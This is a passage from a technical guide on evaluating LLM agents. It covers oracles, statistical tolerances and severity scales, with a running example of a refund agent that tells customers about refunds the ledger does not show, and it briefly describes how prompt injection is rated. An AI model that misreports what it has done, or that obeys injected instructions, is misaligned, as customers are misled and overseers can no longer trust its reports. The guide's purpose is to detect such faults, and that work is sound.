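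A model that makes the same mistake every time satisfies any relation that only requires consistency. If the refund agent announces a nonexistent refund however the customer phrases the question, it will pass a paraphrase test. A better test would change the ledger, keep the conversation the same, and check that the agent announces a refund if and only if the ledger shows one.

### Comparison with another version or model

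Differential testing gives the same input to two programs, or two versions of one program, and treats disagreement as a possible fault. It is useful when a company replaces the model behind an agent and wants to know what changed. But a disagreement does not show which one is wrong, and the test misses any fault they share.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of relying on a single comparison program. They tested whether a set of test inputs catches more faulty programs after software adds altered copies of the inputs. When one accepted program supplied the "correct" outputs, the altered copies seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught on the 114 problems by 11.6 percentage points for one model and 12.6 for the other. They then ran the same inputs through the other accepted programs and dropped every test on which any of them failed or disagreed. The gain shrank to about 2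 points for both models.

Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs, and from their joint verdicts the researchers estimated that 94.4% of all disputed inputs were invalid, meaning that the problem did not allow them. The programs' outputs on those inputs therefore meant little. However, 3.6% of the disputed inputs were valid, so disagreement within the panel is strong evidence of a bad test but not proof.

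Agreement between language models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks, because the models often make the same mistakes. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

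*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that related models share errors and that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models. In one surprising case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports shared, confident errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but it compared them on only 46 questions.

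A second model is therefore a poor substitute for the ledger. If the payment software returns an ambiguous message and the agent concludes that the refund went through, a second model reading the same message may well conclude the same.

### LLM judges and human experts

An LLM judge can decide questions about meaning that fixed rules cannot, such as whether a customer agreed to a change before the agent made it. The evaluator gives the judge a rubric, a written set of criteria for the verdict. Without one, the judge applies the model's default standards of good behaviour.

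Quan and colleagues let their judge answer only the conversational questions that code can't settle, and they require it to support its verdict with quotations from the run. Code then checks that the quotations are genuine. If they aren't, the question stays undecided. AgentAuditor instead finds earlier interactions that resemble the new one and shows them to the judge with their labels. The judge can use these as precedents, but any mistake in the old labels can carry over into its new verdicts.

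A judge may give different verdicts on the same reply, and the studies of verifiers described earlier suggest that many judges lean towards accepting replies. Checking the judge's quotations helps when it invents evidence. This check is less useful when the agent left something out, because there is nothing to quote, and LLM judges are known to be weak at detecting omissions.

Human experts can handle unusual cases and notice when a rubric doesn't fit. They too can be either the authority that defines a correct result or the mechanism that applies that definition. In 7 of the 11 studies in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* that used human reviewers, the reviewers applied a specification, which was the authority.

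Human reviewers are slow, and they can disagree or let other information sway them. Liang and colleagues did not show each reviewer the programs' behaviour, the method that had produced each input or the other reviewer's verdict. Reviewers could also answer "ambiguous" or "insufficient information" instead of guessing. Quan and colleagues had two authors review all 1,512 of their tool's runs for each of two models. Reviewing every run is feasible for a research project but probably not for a company that tests every new version of its agent, so companies usually have to save expert time for disputed cases and the calibration set.

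### One output or many

An aggregated oracle combines the verdicts that an atomic oracle gives on single runs. Metamorphic testing is a limited form of aggregation because its verdict depends on several outputs.

The repeated observations can come from the system or from the judge. Running the refund agent ten times on one request shows how much the agent varies. Asking a judge ten times about one reply only measures the judge's variation, so it doesn't help predict what the agent would do next time. An evaluator can also combine results across reworded requests, different settings or several judges.

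Dobslaw and colleagues suggest that one failure should fail the whole test for safety, security and compliance. For open-ended text, they suggest a threshold, such as a majority or a minimum pass rate. When the purpose is to learn how stable a system is, they recommend reporting the spread of results. A rule may also give more weight to more reliable judges or more serious scenarios.

A rule that fails a system for a single flagged output magnifies the effect of the oracle's false positives. Suppose a hypothetical oracle wrongly flags 2% of acceptable outputs and its errors are independent. Across 50 acceptable outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A person should therefore confirm a flagged output before it fails the system.

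A majority vote helps only if the judge's errors differ from one verdict to the next. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If the judge misreads the same phrase the same way each time, the majority is wrong as often as a single verdict.

### A procedure for choosing

Recorded state is usually the most dependable evidence, provided the requirement is about state and the evaluation reads it at the right moment. Judges and people are best kept for questions that nothing else can settle. An evaluator can put this into practice as follows:

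1. Write down the authority for the requirement, and ask its owner to confirm any unwritten rule.
2. Split the requirement into yes-or-no questions that each depend on one kind of evidence.
3. Use code for every question that recorded state, logged events or a fixed rule can settle.
4. For the remaining questions, see whether a reference answer or a relation between outputs would be enough.
5. Send what is left to an LLM judge with a rubric, or to a person if the judge is too unreliable or a mistake would be too costly.
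6. Before the run, write the rule that combines the answers, including what happens when one is missing.

AgenTest follows a similar approach. Its airline rule allows a customer to cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old (*C*₁), the airline cancelled the flight (*C*₂), the ticket is in business class (*C*₃), or the customer has insurance that covers the reason (*C*₄). The agent may cancel when *C*₁ ∨ *C*₂ ∨ *C*₃ ∨ *C*₄ is true and must refuse only when ¬*C*₁ ∧ ¬*C*₂ ∧ ¬*C*₃ ∧ ¬*C*₄ is true. A tester who made only one condition false could flag a proper cancellation as a fault, because another condition might still allow it.

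In AgenTest's basic tests, code handled 492 of 579 checks, or 85%. That share probably depends on the setting, since the tested agents work with orderly databases and well-defined tools. Reviewers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations that AgenTest reported, compared with 93 of 200 for IntellAgent, which uses an LLM to judge each conversation. The comparison favours splitting the requirement, but the two tools also ran different tests, and AgenTest's own team did the reviewing.

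Splitting a requirement into separate questions can introduce errors. Of AgenTest's 551 detailed rules, 66 were wrong, and 17 of those had lost a condition. One let the agent compensate a gold member who had never complained about a delay. Someone should therefore compare the questions with the original requirement before the run. Testing one rule at a time also missed some faults that appeared only when a customer made several requests in one conversation. An evaluator can look for these by applying the same questions to longer conversations.

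### The oracle for the refund agent

The refund agent's fault statement splits into two questions. The first is whether the message told the customer that the company had refunded the order. This depends on what the message means, so an LLM judge decides it. The second is whether the ledger contained a refund for that order when the message reached the customer, which code can check.

The code first checks whether the ledger contained the refund. If it did, this fault cannot be present and the judge is not needed. Otherwise, the judge receives the message, the earlier conversation and the order number. It decides only whether the message states that the company has already issued a refund for that order, and it must quote the words that support its answer.

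| Ledger when the message arrived | Does the message assert an issued refund? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refund present | Not needed | Pass |
| No refund | Yes | Fail |
| No refund | No | Pass |
| No refund | Undecided | None; a person reviews it |
| Ledger entry not captured | Not needed | None; the evidence is missing |

A pass here means only that this fault did not appear. The code checks each message the agent sends, and a conversation fails if any message fails.

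The judge needs the earlier messages to tell whether "that's all done for you" refers to a refund or a change of address. It doesn't need the ledger, which could affect how it interprets an ambiguous sentence by showing that no refund exists.

The company could instead ask the judge one broad question, such as "Did the agent lie about a refund?" The verdict would then depend on the ledger, the wording and the agent's intentions together, so if it was wrong, the company would have trouble finding out why. With two questions, the company can check the database query separately and measure the judge's errors on wording alone.

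The company's definition of the fault determines which wording counts, and the judge only applies that definition. The rubric includes the examples from the record: "I've refunded your order" and "you should see the money shortly" count, while "I've asked the billing team to refund you" does not. The company should decide whether unlisted replies such as "your refund is being processed" count, and add the answer to the rubric. Otherwise the judge's verdict will depend on its own knowledge and may change after an update.

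## Telling acceptable variation from material failure

The refund agent will rarely produce the same text in two runs on the same request. An evaluation will overwhelm the team with false positives if it flags every difference, and will miss real faults if it attributes every difference to chance.

### Wording, chance and real change

Runs can differ in three ways. The wording can change while the effect stays the same. An unchanged system can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The failure rate can also change, usually because someone has altered the model, the prompt or the surrounding software.

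All three appear in a small experiment by Dobslaw and colleagues. They asked DroidAgent, a program that operates Android apps, to create a flashcard deck called "Computer Science", and ran the task ten times with each of two models. With GPT-4o it succeeded nine times, in seven or eight steps. In one run the agent selected the text field and typed the name in a single step, and in another it took two steps, but both runs created the same deck. In the one failed run, the agent strayed from a permission prompt into the app's information page. Nothing had changed between runs, so that failure was due to chance.

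With GPT-3.5, the agent succeeded only once in ten attempts. If the two models were equally good at this task, a gap that wide would appear in only about 0.1% of such comparisons, so the difference in rates is almost certainly real, though it was measured on only one task.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace how a small difference in text can lead to a different action and then a different outcome. In their example, a customer-support agent given the same message might ask a clarifying question, check the account, or recommend passing the case to a person. Any of these could be acceptable, so an evaluator should compare the agent's actions and their outcomes before comparing the wording.

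### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The temperature setting controls how likely the system is to pick a token other than the most probable one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical replies.

Repeated runs of the same prompt often produce different replies, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

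The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The difference rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then follows from that token.

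Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's outputs when it processed inputs alone and in batches of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the top two tokens' scores were closest.

Such rare changes can still affect a score, because a long answer contains thousands of tokens. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the combinations. With a more precise number format, its accuracy was the same on all 12.

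Thinking Machines also kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. Even the better of two versions slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42. Customers who reach a model through a provider's API usually can't make this change, and some can't choose the temperature either. GPT-6 Astra always uses reasoning, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests that use it. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model requires the temperature to be set to 1 or left unset.

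A quick repeatability test can also mislead. For one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the scores at more than half of the positions. A team that tested only the 512-token inputs would wrongly conclude that its system was perfectly repeatable.

Perfect repeatability wouldn't help to measure a failure rate, because 1,000 runs of one request that must all give the same reply contain no more information than one run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature zero,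 because it then always gives the answer it was more likely to give.

The same effect could hide a fault. A false refund message that appears in 30% of runs at the temperature customers use might never appear at temperature zero. Evaluators should test at the setting customers use, and use repeatable settings only to reproduce failures they have already found.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Beyond Reproducibility*, a 2026 analysis of several processors and models, found that rounding also shifts probabilities at temperatures above zero, mainly for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Agents have further sources of variation, such as a database that changes between runs or a payment service that times out. Hydari and Iqbal suggest controlling for these by replaying recorded tool responses.

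### A test of materiality

A difference between two texts is material if it would break the stated requirement, or if it would change what the user does or what happens in the world. The second condition covers harm that whoever wrote the requirement did not foresee. Any other difference is acceptable variation, no matter how much the texts differ.

The four invented replies below show how this works for the refund agent. In each case, the customer has asked for a refund and the ledger contains no refund.

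| Reply | What the customer is likely to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I have requested a refund." | Wait for a decision | Acceptable if the agent did send a request |
| "Your refund is on its way." | Stop asking and wait for the money | Material; an instance of this fault |
| "Your refund is being processed." | Probably stop asking and wait for the money | Material if no request is pending |
| "You'll have your refund by Friday." | Wait until Friday | A promise, so not this fault; material if no refund arrives |

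The first reply leaves the outcome open. If the agent never sent the request, the customer is waiting for a decision that nobody will make. That is also a material failure, but it breaks a different requirement and needs its own record. The second reply breaks the refund requirement, since a refund can't be on its way if nobody has issued it.

"Your refund is being processed" is harder to judge. It may be accurate if the request is in the payment system's queue, but if the request failed, the customer will wait for money that nobody is sending, as with the second reply. The company can widen the fault statement to cover this case or write a separate record. Either way, the evaluation needs to capture pending requests as well as completed refunds.

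A ledger query on the day of the conversation can't show whether the company kept its promise on Friday, because that evidence arrives later.

The test depends on evaluators' predictions about customers, which may be wrong. The company could check them against how often customers who received each reply got in touch again. The severity of a material failure is a separate question.

### Why one run is weak evidence

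The materiality test applies to individual replies. To judge a system, an evaluator also has to know how often it fails, and a single run gives very little information about that. If a failure has probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A failure that occurs in 5% of runs has only a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, or 299 if the failure occurs in 1% of runs.

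Comparing single runs can also suggest a change where there is none. Suppose two versions of an agent both fail 5% of the time and a tester runs each once. In almost 10% of such comparisons, one version will pass and the other will fail. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing evaluation results, makes a similar point about whole benchmarks, where one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

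### Baseline, tolerance and confidence interval

A baseline is the failure rate of the version used for comparison, measured with the same scenarios, oracle and observation points. The tolerance can be an absolute limit, such as "no more than 2% of conversations", or a limit on the change from the baseline, such as "no more than one percentage point higher".

It is safer to limit both the failure rate itself and how much it can rise between releases. If a team compares each release only with the previous one, ten releases in a row could each be 0.9 points worse and all pass, although the failure rate would have risen by nine points. An absolute limit prevents this, as does comparing every release with the original baseline.

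The measured rate is only an estimate, so the record should give a confidence interval with it. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. For a measured rate *p* from *n* independent conversations, the usual approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

The square root is the standard error. If an agent fails in 8 of 200 conversations, the measured rate is 4% and the interval runs from 1.3% to 6.7%. The approximation is poor when failures are few, and with no failures it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, runs from 2.0% to 7.7% in this example.

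These calculations cover only chance. If the oracle misses real failures, the rate needs a separate correction.

### "No significant change" and "within tolerance"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed. At the usual 5% level, it gives a false positive in 5% of comparisons between identical systems. A nonsignificant result may mean that the versions are alike or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

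In an equivalence test, the evaluator must instead show that the change lies within a tolerance *ε*. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, use the standard method, two one-sided tests. One test has to rule out a change of −*ε* or lower, and the other a change of +*ε* or higher. The evaluator has shown equivalence only if both succeed. A small, noisy study will normally fail this test, although it could easily find "no significant change".

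The invented comparisons below use a tolerance of one percentage point. The interval is for the change in the failure rate, in percentage points.

| Old and new failure rate | Conversations per version | 95% interval for the change | Significant? | Compared with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2% | 200 | −2.7 to +2.7 | No | Undecided |
| 2% and 4% | 200 | −1.3 to +5.3 | No | Undecided |
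| 2% and 2.4% | 20,000 | +0.1 to +0.7 | Yes | Shown to be within it |
| 2% and 4% | 5,000 | +1.3 to +2.7 | Yes | Shown to exceed it |

In the first comparison, the two versions had the same measured rate, but 200 conversations were too few to rule out a rise of more than two points. In the third, the new version was almost certainly worse, but by less than the company had decided to accept. Two one-sided tests at the 5% level correspond to a 90% interval, so the 95% intervals here are slightly stricter.

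A significance test can penalise precision. Zhu and colleagues evaluated methods for estimating a model's accuracy from a few labelled examples. With 20 examples, one method's average estimate was almost exactly right, but its results varied so little that the small remaining error was statistically significant (*p* = 0.044), and the method failed the test. Random sampling passed, although its estimates were noisier.

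Published evaluations have started to report both kinds of result. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean. Four models had a statistically significant gap between the languages, but none of those gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models tested for equivalence were within the declared tolerance of 10 points. That tolerance suits the puzzles' broad difficulty levels, but it would be too wide for a fault with a 2% baseline, because the failure rate could rise sixfold and stay within it.

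*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a tolerance of five points in advance and compared models on 635 written rules. One system based on GPT-5.3 proved equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that tolerance. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 supported equivalence only within seven points, so the paper reports near-parity. Each model ran once per rule at temperature zero, so the paper does not measure variation between runs.

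For most faults, only a rise in the failure rate is a problem, so the appropriate test is a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the new version is not worse by more than the tolerance. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator. When the method also required that the model not be better than a human by more than the same tolerance, the pass rate for the better model fell from 98.4% to 3.0%.

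A large fall in failures is still worth investigating, because the refund agent might have stopped discussing refunds or the evaluation might have stopped capturing its messages.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 4%. The calculation needs a significance level, here 5% two-sided, and the power, which is the chance of detecting the change if it is real. With 80% power, the number of independent conversations for each version is about

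*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The evaluator would expect about 23 failures from one version and 46 from the other. With only 200 conversations per version, the chance of detecting the doubling would be about 22%.

Smaller differences take many more conversations to detect. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 3% one takes about 3,820 conversations per version. Showing that a new version is within tolerance can also take thousands. If both versions really fail 2% of the time, each needs about 3,080 conversations for an 80% chance that the 95% interval stays below a one-point rise.

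Running both versions on the same scenarios can reduce these numbers. Some scenarios are hard for both versions, and comparing results scenario by scenario removes that shared difficulty from the noise. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference when the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The reduction will be smaller if failures are mostly random from run to run.

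### Why ten repeats of 40 scenarios are not 400 tests

All these sample sizes hold only if the conversations are independent. Repeated runs of one scenario share the same customer, order and problem, so they are not independent evidence about the agent in general. If the agent mishandles payment timeouts, it will probably fail many repeats of the timeout scenario and few repeats of the others.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes treating such repeats as separate observations as a recognised statistical error. It cites a formula from survey research for the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

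design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1).

Here *n* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how closely runs of the same scenario resemble one another. Ten repeats of 40 scenarios are equivalent to 400 independent tests if *ρ* is 0, and to 40 if *ρ* is 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and they are equivalent to about 73. Raising the number of repeats from 10 to 29 would give 1,160 conversations, which would be enough to tell 2% from 4% if they were independent, but with *ρ* at 0.5 they are equivalent to only about 77 independent tests.

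Miller found effects of this kind in real evaluations. On a mathematics benchmark with 250 questions, each in several languages, allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.9 times as large. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it made the standard error about three times as large.

The simplest remedy is to average the results within each scenario and calculate the standard error from the 40 averages. Rewordings of one scenario belong in the same group. Software such as *evalci* can do these calculations, but the usual methods tend to understate the error when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a common minimum, so 40 scenarios are slightly too few.

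Extra runs are therefore usually better used on new scenarios than on repeats. Repeats are still useful for finding which scenarios fail intermittently. If the evaluator is testing whether one particular scenario has a 5% failure rate, all 59 runs should be of that scenario.

### When one failure is enough

A material failure can fall within the tolerance. If the company can find and correct the mistakes, it may decide to release an agent that gives a few customers wrong information. But for some faults, such as showing one customer another's card details or permanently deleting a company's data, a single confirmed failure should fail the system whatever the rate, because it proves that the system can do this and thousands of correct runs do not undo the harm.

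Under this rule, the verdict depends partly on the number of runs. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of failing a test of 100 runs and about a 63% chance of failing a test of 1,000, so a team could improve its chances of passing by testing less. The record therefore has to specify the minimum number of runs as well as the rule. Even then, a pass does not establish that the true failure rate is zero.

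A low overall failure rate can also hide a failure that happens every time under particular conditions. If payment timeouts occur in 1% of conversations and the agent announces a false refund after every one, the overall failure rate is only 1%. Reporting the rate separately for each trigger condition would show that it is 100% after timeouts.

### Can a tolerance excuse a known fault?

Tolerances are easy to abuse. A team that knows its agent fails 3% of the time can declare a tolerance of 5% and report a pass. The usual remedy is to require the team to set the tolerance before the run.

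*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) preregistered tolerances for deciding which pairs of models were similar enough to compare, then repeated the analysis with the tolerances halved and doubled. The number of eligible pairs rose from none to one to three as the tolerances widened, but the hypothesis under test failed every time, so the conclusion did not depend on which of the three settings was used. A fault-detection record can include the same check with almost no extra work.

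The team also has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good, it will record too many passes, even with a sound tolerance. Dobslaw and colleagues point to sequential stopping rules, which allow a test to end early while controlling error rates.

Fixing the tolerance beforehand is only a partial answer, since a team may already know the old version's failure rate when it chooses the limit. The record should therefore also justify the number by something other than the system's own performance, such as human performance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets its tolerance for replacing a human annotator by multiplying the variation among human annotators by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. A company could similarly measure how often its human staff announce refunds that don't exist, though careless staff would produce a generous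 limit for the agent too.

Harm to customers is a better basis for setting the tolerance. At 100,000 conversations a month, a tolerance of 2% allows up to 2,000 conversations with a false refund message. Writing that number beside the percentage makes it harder to justify a limit chosen for convenience. Zhu and colleagues offer an algorithm that chooses the tolerance to suit the number of labelled examples available. That may help in comparing estimation methods, but the tolerance for a fault should not depend on the testing budget, because a small budget does not make false refund messages more acceptable to the customers who receive them.

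## Setting severity criteria that graders apply alike

A company can't sensibly set a tolerance, the limit on how often a fault may occur, without knowing how bad each failure is. A few false refund messages a month may be acceptable if they make customers call again, but far fewer will be if they make customers miss a deadline for getting their money back. The record therefore needs a severity scale that different graders apply in the same way.

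### What severity leaves out

Severity is separate from frequency, but a report can combine the two by giving a failure rate for each severity level. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, reports that models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model.

Severity should also not depend on how sure the grader is that the failure is real. A grader who doubts whether "your refund is being processed" breaks the requirement may call it minor as a compromise, and the record will show a minor failure instead of an uncertain one. It is better to rate the consequences as if the failure were real and note the doubt separately.

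Repair priority depends on severity, the failure rate and how much work the repair takes. A fault with moderate consequences may come first if it affects thousands of customers and takes an hour to fix. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender Vulnerability Management gets a smarter exposure score*, a Microsoft product manager made a similar distinction between how severe vulnerabilities are and which repairs to focus on first. Microsoft (2026) said in May that it was keeping its criteria for requiring a fix, even though people were discovering more vulnerabilities. A team that lowers its severity ratings because it has too many failures to handle can no longer compare its results over time.

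*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes scales that measure harm that has already occurred from scales that measure potential harm when the outcome is unknown. Evaluations before release need a scale for potential harm, because no real customer receives the test messages. The grader has to judge what would plausibly follow, given the facts in the conversation. Without the word "plausibly", graders could count almost any failure as a disaster, since even a late refund could lead to one in unlikely circumstances.

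### Levels based on consequences

Graders can apply a severity level more easily if its description specifies who is harmed, how badly, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether anyone would notice it in time.

Medicine has the most developed severity scales. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used the World Health Organization's five levels of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Mild harm needs at most minor treatment. Moderate harm needs a further procedure, lengthens a hospital stay or has lasting effects. Severe harm needs a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life or has major lasting effects. The boundary between moderate and severe still depends partly on the word "major", so graders need examples.

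*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLM judges find errors in notes of medical consultations, especially missing facts. To grade an error's severity, graders answer a series of questions in a fixed order. An error is "critical" if a clinician would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safety net. It is "supporting" if it only weakens the note as a record, and "peripheral" otherwise. Graders are meant to ignore how dramatic the topic sounds, so a missing drug allergy is critical, while a vividly described symptom that went away by itself may be peripheral.

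Examples define severity levels more firmly. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) gives its judge written examples at levels 1, 3 and 5 for rating treatment advice. "Stop your insulin" is a 5, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse is a 1. The judge can use 2 or 4 for a reply that falls between two examples.

The examples should include omissions, which are easy to underrate because graders have no alarming sentence to point to. In *First, do NOHARM*, most severe errors were omissions, and a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

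Microsoft's severity classification for AI vulnerabilities applies the same principle to security. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The classification rates this as critical if the attacker can steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and one level lower, "important", if the user has to click something first. It rates attacks that reconstruct training data as important if the data is confidential, moderate if it is general business data, and low if it is public.

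This works well for attacks, but the scheme gives no severity rating to harmful or false content, and Microsoft only decides whether such content is in scope for investigation. The refund agent's false message might not be in scope, because the closest category covers false content "created with the intent to deceive". Microsoft also considers how easy a vulnerability is to exploit, which is closer to likelihood than to consequence. Including ease of exploitation makes sense when an attacker can choose the easiest route, but for an accidental fault it would count frequency twice.

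### A scale for the refund agent

The invented scale below covers harm to customers. Each boundary case describes a situation close to the level and gives the correct rating.

| Level | What plausibly happens | Example | Boundary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The customer learns the truth before relying on the message. | The agent corrects itself in its next message. | The customer leaves before the correction arrives: moderate. |
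| Moderate | The customer waits or has to contact the company again, but still gets the refund and loses nothing else. | No money arrives, the customer asks again, and staff issue the refund. | The customer pays an overdraft fee while waiting: serious. |
| Serious | The customer loses money or something else of value, and the company can fully make up for it. | The customer spends the expected money and pays an overdraft fee, which the company repays. | The customer cannot afford medicine and goes without it: critical. |
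| Critical | The customer suffers a loss that nobody can undo, or that nobody is likely to notice until it is too late. | The customer stops asking, the deadline for refunds passes, and the money is gone. | The deadline passes, but the company will still pay because the message is on file: moderate. |

Graders start with the worst level and stop at the first "yes":

1. Would the customer plausibly suffer a loss that nobody could undo, or that nobody would notice in time? If so, the failure is critical.
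2. Would the customer plausibly lose money or something else of value? If so, it is serious.
3. Would the customer have to wait or contact the company again? If so, it is moderate.
4. Otherwise, it is minor.

The answers depend on the company's other safeguards. If staff compare the agent's messages with the ledger every night, they will catch most false announcements before any deadline passes. The record should state which safeguards graders may assume, or one grader will rely on the nightly check and another will not.

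Graders also need facts about the customer, because without them the message "I've refunded your order" could have any of the four consequences. The evaluator can write these facts, such as a refund deadline the next day, into each test scenario and assign it a severity level in advance. Graders would then lower the level only if the agent corrected itself in time.

Two medical studies had experts rate the test material. Lopez and colleagues had clinicians rate 259 ill-advised suggestions, then counted how often each model repeated the harmful ones. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), three radiologists rated the possible wrong answers without seeing any model's answers, so a model's reputation or fluent style could not influence their ratings.

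### Whether written criteria improve agreement

Raw agreement is a poor measure of how well two graders apply a scale, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each level. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

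Fox and colleagues first had two successive models from one family work without a rubric to grade 171 details that a note could get wrong. The models agreed on 66% of them, but kappa was only 0.177. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The models also differed in a consistent direction. One called 37 details critical out of the 52 that the other called supporting.

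With the written rubric, two models agreed on 86.5% of 683 details, and kappa was 0.662. These two models also came from different families and graded a different set of items, so the rubric was not the only change. When Fox and colleagues used the rubric with the original, harder way of matching items, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. This is a fairer comparison with 0.177, and it suggests that most of the improvement came from the rubric.

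Agreement doesn't show that the grades are right. The rubric made the models grade more harshly. On 472 of the details, one model family went from calling 51% critical to calling 64% critical. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to separate sets of errors from real notes, 32 in total. They matched the existing grade on 25 and were never more than one level away. One clinician was an author of the study, and one tended to grade more harshly than the existing grades while the other tended to grade more leniently, so this small check supports the rubric but doesn't show whether it is too harsh.

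Graders seem to agree less on severity than on correctness. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), two LLM judges agreed with a kappa of 0.856 on whether an answer was accurate, 0.599 on whether it was harmful, and 0.369 on how severe the harm was.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, especially if one severity level is rare. Suppose two graders rate 100 failures. They both rate the same two as critical, each rates two more as critical that the other does not, and they agree that the remaining 94 are not critical. Their raw agreement is 96%, but kappa is about 0.48. The low kappa is a useful warning here because the graders agreed on only two of the six failures that either of them rated as critical.

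In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) used Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa, because kappa can understate agreement on such uneven data. Their oncologists' AC1 for critical errors was 0.94, but most of the paragraphs they rated had no errors, so that figure mainly reflects agreement about where critical errors were absent. A record should include the full table of the two graders' ratings, since no single coefficient shows whether they agreed on the worst cases.

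For a scale with ordered levels, weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. Lopez and colleagues had two clinicians rate 114 of the suggestions. Unweighted kappa was 0.716, and a weighting that penalised large disagreements most raised it to 0.881, so most of the disagreements were small.

### When two graders disagree

A record needs a rule for settling disagreements between graders, and the rules in published studies differ. Fox and colleagues took the lower grade for the 92 details on which their models differed, to guard against inflated severity. Lopez and colleagues took the more severe grade. The radiology study used the majority of three ratings, or the median if there was no majority.

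To see the effect of each rule on a single severity level, suppose each grader rates 80% of critical failures as critical and 90% of non-critical failures as less severe, and that graders make mistakes independently. In this invented example, a "positive" is a failure that the rule classes as critical.

| Rule | Sensitivity for critical failures | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 80% | 90% |
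| Two graders, lower grade | 64% | 99% |
| Two graders, more severe grade | 96% | 81% |
| Three graders, majority | 90% | 97% |

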